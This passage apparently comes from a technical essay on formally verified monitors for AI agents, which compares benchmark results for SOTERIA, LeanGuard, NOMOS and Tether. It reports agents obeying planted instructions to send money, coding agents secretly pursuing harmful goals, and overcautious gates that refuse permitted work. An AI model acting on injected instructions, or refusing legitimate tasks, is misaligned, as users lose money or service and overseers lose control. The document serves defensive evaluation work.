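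Even here, verification tools can return wrong results or run out of time. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from the fourth-placed tool, and one from the winner, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. They name independently checkable proofs as a longer-term goal. On six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify, α,β-CROWN reached the limit of 1,000 seconds per problem on 2,994 of 60,000 problems.

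In the competition's language benchmark, safeNLP, one of the two networks recognizes when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the list. For each sentence, the benchmark's creators generated rewordings and drew the smallest box containing their numerical versions. A solver can prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. But nobody has proved that the next user's wording will fall inside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

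The fraud network's precondition is a range of amounts, but the payments agent's would be something like "Mira has asked for her rent to be paid", and nobody knows how to write down the set of texts that mean this. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that no adequate mathematical model of tokens and changes of meaning exists yet, and that solver-based methods work only on small networks so far. It predicts that some properties will become checkable on models with billions of parameters.

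Size therefore looks more likely than the missing precondition to become less of an obstacle. The largest model in the BEAVER tests has about 500 times as many parameters as the competition's image classifier. Better algorithms and hardware can narrow such a gap, but they wouldn't supply the precondition.

### How far formal specifications can reach

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, expect formal methods to go much further. They propose that AI systems come with a quantitative safety guarantee built from a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification. The Z policy for the payments agent is a small example. Its world model is Bank and the tools' schemas, one specification is that nobody except the client loses money, and the verifier is a proof.

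Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had better theory.

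The doubts, including those in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, mainly concern the first two parts. Wadhwa and colleagues, who build verifiers, write that properties such as harmfulness have no complete formal specification. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm and causation are hard to formalize in general, but suggest using definitions for particular contexts, or several specifications at once, possibly learned from data.

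The optimists have the stronger argument about the model's choices. Sterling's proof and *Proof-Carrying Contracts* both give guarantees that don't depend on trusting the model, and a bank can cap transfers at 5,000 without a general theory of harm. But these guarantees rest on a much narrower description of the world than the one Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind, which should include every future effect relevant to safety.

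Doubts about formal verification are stronger for rules that depend on what a message means, such as whether it is misleading. A specification learned from data is a classifier, so a proof based on it inherits the classifier's misses. Using several specifications helps only where they make different mistakes. A verifier could require a message to satisfy all of them, which would cause more false alarms, but a misleading message that every specification accepts would still get through.

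How to handle tools with unknown effects depends on how much of the environment the developer controls. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend world models that overestimate what could happen. Using such a model leads to refusing every command in an unrestricted shell, but still allows plenty of useful work in a confined one. Email is harder because its effects depend on what people do after reading it, which the developer can't confine.

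Error rates fit the optimists' definition, which accepts either a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. BEAVER already provides such bounds for individual prompts. But an agent's inputs change in use, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves warn that powerful AI will create situations that no test anticipated. They also show how two safeguards that each fail at most once in n cases could together fail at most once in n² cases, if their failures are independent. They suggest using an ensemble of different models to detect malicious inputs. Bhardwaj and colleagues' results support using different models, but a developer would still have to measure how often the models fail together before claiming the lower failure rate.

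## What tests of enforced specifications have found

Researchers have tested SOTERIA, LeanGuard, Tether and the gate in *NOMOS* on whole tasks, run live or replayed from recordings. None of the four uses Z, but they enforce the same kinds of conditions as the schemas for the payments agent. The results therefore show how enforcement affects an agent, but not whether people write better conditions in Z than in another language.

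Three of the four systems were tested on τ²-bench, where the agent serves customers of an airline, a shop or a phone company. A language model plays the customer, and a task counts as completed mainly if the database ends up in the right state. In the table, each arrow goes from the agent's result without the monitor to the same agent's result with it.

| System | Task set | What it enforced | Effect on violations or attacks | Cost |
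|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOTERIA | 207 airline, shop and file tasks; four models | 98 rules on the order of calls, their arguments and where data came from | 100% of runs had no violation, against 42% to 93% for other methods | With Claude Opus 4.6, $0.32 → $0.80 per airline task |
| LeanGuard, ordinary use | 278 airline, shop and telecom tasks; five models | 45 rules | At least 33 → 0 forbidden calls executed | Tasks completed: 72.7% → 70.9% |
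| LeanGuard, under attack | 2,611 harmless and attack cases from DTap; five models | Eight rules, with permission to read but not to change anything | Direct attacks that succeeded: 57.9% → 5.9% | Ordinary tasks completed: 53.1% → 12.5% |
| *NOMOS*, ordinary use | 164 airline and shop tasks, four or five runs each; one model | 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules | Changes that broke a rule: 66.3% → 2.6% (airline), 30.8% → 6.9% (shop) | Tasks completed: 39.2% → 47.6% (airline), 52.4% → 50.2% (shop) |
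| *NOMOS*, under attack | 16 banking tasks, each with nine attacks, run twice; one model | Three rules | Attacks that succeeded: 46.5% → 0% | Ordinary tasks completed: 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Tether | 1,934 recorded runs of coding agents | 24 rules | Blocked all 344 attack runs | Blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs |

### Why violation rates differ so much

The measured violation rates of unguarded agents vary widely across these tests. He and colleagues found that agents broke at least one of the sets of rules they were tested against in 18% to 42% of airline runs, depending on the model. *NOMOS* reports that 66.3% of the calls that changed airline data violated the hand-written rules it uses for counting. Sankar and colleagues found forbidden calls that took effect in only 28 of 1,390 unguarded runs (2%) across the airline, shop and telecom tasks.

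SOTERIA and LeanGuard differ in both the models they use and how they define a violation. Under SOTERIA's rules, an agent that cancels a booking without first calling the flown-flights check commits a violation, even if no flight has departed. LeanGuard instead checks the airline's database to see whether a flight has departed.

The rate also depends on how the rules treat the customer's confirmation. The airline's policy requires the agent to get a yes before it changes anything, but doesn't make clear whether one yes can cover two changes announced together. The rate is 66.3% if each change needs its own yes, and 36.8% if one yes can cover the whole batch. Sankar and colleagues left confirmations out of their count because they couldn't check consent in the recordings of unguarded runs.

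### The plan and the monitor

To find out whether SOTERIA's check of the plan or its check of each call prevents violations, He and colleagues added one part at a time on the 50 airline tasks. Success here means completing the task without breaking a rule:

| Set-up | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Success, GPT-5.4-mini | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash | Success, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plan that nobody checks | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
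| A verified plan | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| A verified plan with reusable parts | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| The same, plus the monitor | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verifying the plan removed only three violations for each model. Reusable parts, such as a ready-made procedure for cancelling a booking, made plans shorter and more likely to pass verification, but violations stayed at about the same level. Only the monitor eliminated violations, because a model can depart from its plan while carrying it out. A bank that can build either a plan verifier or a monitor, but not both, should therefore build the monitor.

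With Gemini, the monitor that He and colleagues added made the agent obey the rules. The agent completed 62% of the tasks both with and without the monitor, but without it, rule violations disqualified more than a third of those completed tasks.

### Whether the agent still finishes its tasks

With Claude Opus 4.6, SOTERIA succeeded on 88% of airline tasks, compared with 56% for the best alternative. Part of this gap exists because a task with a violation didn't count as a success. Without that rule, the best alternative would have scored 70%.

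SOTERIA succeeded on 90.4% of shop tasks, while Opus without a guard completed only 53.5%, even when violations were ignored. Unguarded Opus often gathered all the information it needed and then handed the customer to a human. In one case it made 11 lookups for an exchange that it never carried out. SOTERIA's plan specified which change to make and when.

SOTERIA lowered task completion on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files and documents. Opus completed 30.2% of tasks without a guard and 18.6% with SOTERIA. SOTERIA comes out ahead only if runs with violations count as failures, which reduces the unguarded figure to 11.6%. He and colleagues also repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller planning budget. SOTERIA averaged 50.8% success, and AgentSpec, which checks rules on each call without a plan, averaged 48.0%. The 95% confidence intervals overlap,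 so the plan's advantage over a simpler monitor is uncertain for this model.

SOTERIA makes a new plan each time the customer replies, so using it on airline tasks multiplied the cost by about two and a half with Opus and four with GPT-5.4-mini. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and using SOTERIA on them with Opus cut the cost by more than half.

The wording of a refusal also affects how many tasks agents complete. When LeanGuard reported only that a call hadn't run, the share of tasks completed fell from 72.7% to 68.9%, which is unlikely to be chance. When it named the broken rule and added a hint, the share was 70.9%, and that smaller drop could be chance. Agents also made fewer blocked calls with the hint (719) than without it (983). This supports putting a reason in *result!*, as the payments schemas do, although agents later carried out only 9.1% of refused actions properly with the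 hint, compared with 5.5% without it.

Sankar and colleagues also had Lean search for a small edit that would make a refused call acceptable, such as sending a refund to the card that paid for the order. It found one for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by wrong argument values, typically in 2 milliseconds. The search ran on recordings, so the agents never received these suggestions. For payments, a monitor should suggest such edits but not apply them, because Mira may not want to pay a shop only 1,000 of the 2,000 she owes.

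### Doing nothing can score well

A monitor that refuses every call has perfect conformance. Reporting completed tasks beside conformance should expose it, but some benchmarks reward inaction.

With Llama-3.3-70B, the agent in *NOMOS* passed 22.8% of airline runs without the gate and 46.8% with it. The gate allowed only 28 changes in 250 runs, yet 117 runs passed, so at least 89 of the passing runs changed nothing. Each task ran five times, so those 89 runs cover at least 18 of the 50 tasks. An agent can pass these tasks without changing anything, presumably because the customer wants something the airline must refuse. An agent that passed only 18 tasks would score 36%, which is higher than Llama's 22.8% without the gate.

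The improvement is still real, because an agent that correctly refuses a cancellation has done its job. But it doesn't show that the gated agent can make the changes customers are entitled to. Testers could distinguish correct refusals from the ability to make permitted changes by reporting separate results for tasks that require a change, and by including a monitor that refuses every change as a baseline.

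### Results under attack

DTap tests direct attacks, where the harmful instruction comes through the user's request, and indirect attacks, where it is hidden in something the agent reads. LeanGuard greatly reduced the success rate of direct attacks and cut that of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the agent had no permission to change anything. In travel, finance and legal tasks, no direct attacks succeeded, but the agent also completed no ordinary tasks.

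The telecom results are more informative because ordinary telecom tasks rarely need a change. The success rate of direct attacks in telecom fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while the agent still completed about 75% of ordinary tasks. Across all domains, LeanGuard's runs failed 1,918 ordinary cases that the unguarded agents had solved. LeanGuard had refused to register a medical patient in 992 of these cases, and 810 needed a change that nobody had authorized. The drop to 12.5% therefore reflects the permissions more than the method of checking them. A working deployment would have to grant some of these permissions, and this test doesn't show how many attacks would then succeed.

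LeanGuard allowed no changes in any of the 289 attacks that still succeeded. The harm was in the agent's reply, such as a false bill amount. Among customer-service and travel attacks that the benchmark scores only by the reply, 41.0% succeeded without LeanGuard and 30.2% with it.

The banking test in *NOMOS* is closer to the payments agent. Its main rule lets the agent pay only people whom the user named or who appear in past transactions. AgentDojo, which supplied the tasks, has no written policy, so the researchers wrote one. They revised it after seeing ordinary runs, so the 70.8% for ordinary tasks isn't from a fresh test.

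The rule also blocks a legitimate payment when a user asks the agent to pay a bill and the account number appears only in the bill. The gate can't distinguish this request from an attack, because in both cases the account number comes from a document. On AgentDojo's other tasks, which depend more on what the agent reads, the gate reduced the share of tasks completed by up to 76 percentage points.

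Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena, in which coding agents do normal work, sometimes while also pursuing a hidden harmful goal. They compared it with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command. With its default rules, Auto Mode blocked 91.6% of the attack runs and 9.7% of the harmless ones. When the researchers gave it Tether's policy, it blocked 89.2% of the attack runs and 3.5% of the harmless ones. Tether blocked 100% of the attack runs and 4.7% of the harmless ones.

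Tether's 100% covers only runs whose actions it can model, so it excludes runs with background processes or database queries. Sistla and colleagues estimate that no formal monitor could evaluate 28.2% of the runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena, because the harm lies in the content, such as malicious code in a file that the agent is allowed to edit. They refined the policy using runs from the benchmarks, so false alarms may be more common on new work.

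Replaying a recording can't show whether a blocked agent would have finished its task another way. The test also contained far more attacks than most companies would see. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, Tether would, at the same error rate, block about 46 harmless runs for every attack it blocked.

### What a zero leaves out

LeanGuard's zero and SOTERIA's 100% were nearly guaranteed because each system uses the same rules to block calls and to count violations. To find out what the rules miss, testers need a measure that doesn't depend on them.

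Sankar and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, as a separate judge to compare each executed call with the benchmark's full written policy, including the parts that the Lean rules leave out. It flagged 9.7% of the unguarded runs, 5.6% of the runs with bare refusals and 6.5% of those with hints. LeanGuard had allowed every call that the judge flagged in the guarded runs.

But the judge is uncertain too. It was one of the five models tested, so it graded some of its own runs, and it read the conversation without seeing all the facts that LeanGuard used. Across both guarded set-ups it flagged 182 calls:

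| What the judge objected to | Calls |
|---|---|
| Missing consent, although LeanGuard had a recorded confirmation | 71 |
| A rule that LeanGuard had checked against facts the judge couldn't see, such as whether the customer was abroad | 37 |
| Behaviour that no Lean rule covers, such as handing the customer to a human too early | 69 |
| A call that only read data | 5 |

The 37 look like the judge's mistakes. The 71 are harder to classify, because the model that stood in for the confirmation screen sometimes recorded consent incorrectly. The 69 include real gaps in the Lean policy, but also things the written policy doesn't regulate, such as the order in which the agent handles a customer's requests. The true violation rate under LeanGuard is therefore probably above zero and below 5.6%.

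The violation rates in *NOMOS* come from a second set of handwritten rules that the gate doesn't enforce. To test the checker that applies these rules, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge a sample with a high share of violations. Claude and the checker disagreed on 77 of 159 calls. In 30 of these, the records showed that Claude was wrong; for example, it called four bookings too old for the 24-hour cancellation window, although customers had made them 23 hours earlier. Another 43 disagreements came from different readings of the confirmation rule, and one remained unresolved.

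The checker was wrong in the other three cases. It had no rule against sending a refund to the wrong card or exchanging an item for itself. After the researchers added both rules, the violation rate for the guarded shop agent rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, although the agent's behaviour had not changed. The two new rules accounted for 21 of its 40 violations.

AgentDojo can also report a zero attack success rate when planted instructions have led to payments, because it counts an attack as successful only if it reaches the attacker's goal. In 8 of the 288 attacked banking runs, the agent obeyed a planted instruction to send money but paid somebody already in the account's history. With Llama-3.3-70B, this happened in 11 of 140 runs, and the agent sent $41,250, including four payments of $10,000 during a task in which the user had only asked a question. The official attack success rate was zero for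 both models. Mira's session cap would have stopped each $10,000 payment, but smaller payments to people she had paid before could still have gone through.

### What to ask for

Four measurements, taken together, make a result much easier to judge:

| Measurement | What the tester should report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rules covered | How much of the written policy the formal rules enforce | The compiler in *NOMOS* drew candidate rules from 6 of 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of 12 of the shop policy |
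| Correct calls refused | The share of refusals that were wrong, according to somebody who didn't write the rules | 50 of Tether's 74 false alarms were edits to protected files that the task hadn't asked for |
| Tasks completed | Results with and without the monitor, over repeated runs, with violations counted separately | In *NOMOS*, the chance of completing an airline task three times out of three rose from 23% to 37% |
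| Errors found in the specification | How many rules the authors corrected, and whether they had already seen test results | Without structural checks, the compiler in *NOMOS* produced 14 airline rules, of which 8 could never work |

Comparing two sets of rules can miss wrong refusals when both contain the same mistake. When the researchers replayed the unguarded airline runs, the gate in *NOMOS* refused 228 calls, and the hand-written checker agreed with every refusal. A closer look at a sample found four wrong refusals, in which a customer wanted a better cabin on the same flights. The policy allows this even for basic economy tickets, but the gate and the checker had the same overbroad ban.

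The changes that He and colleagues made to the rules during their audit were probably improvements, but they adjusted the rules on 207 tasks, so the rules still need to be tested on new tasks.

Mira's bank could plan for this before it runs the payments agent. One person would write the schemas, and another would write a checker from the fraud manager's original instructions. The tasks should include permitted payments that bring the total to exactly 5,000, bills whose account number appears only in an email, and requests for which the agent should pay nobody. The bank should keep some tasks hidden from both authors until the schemas are final.
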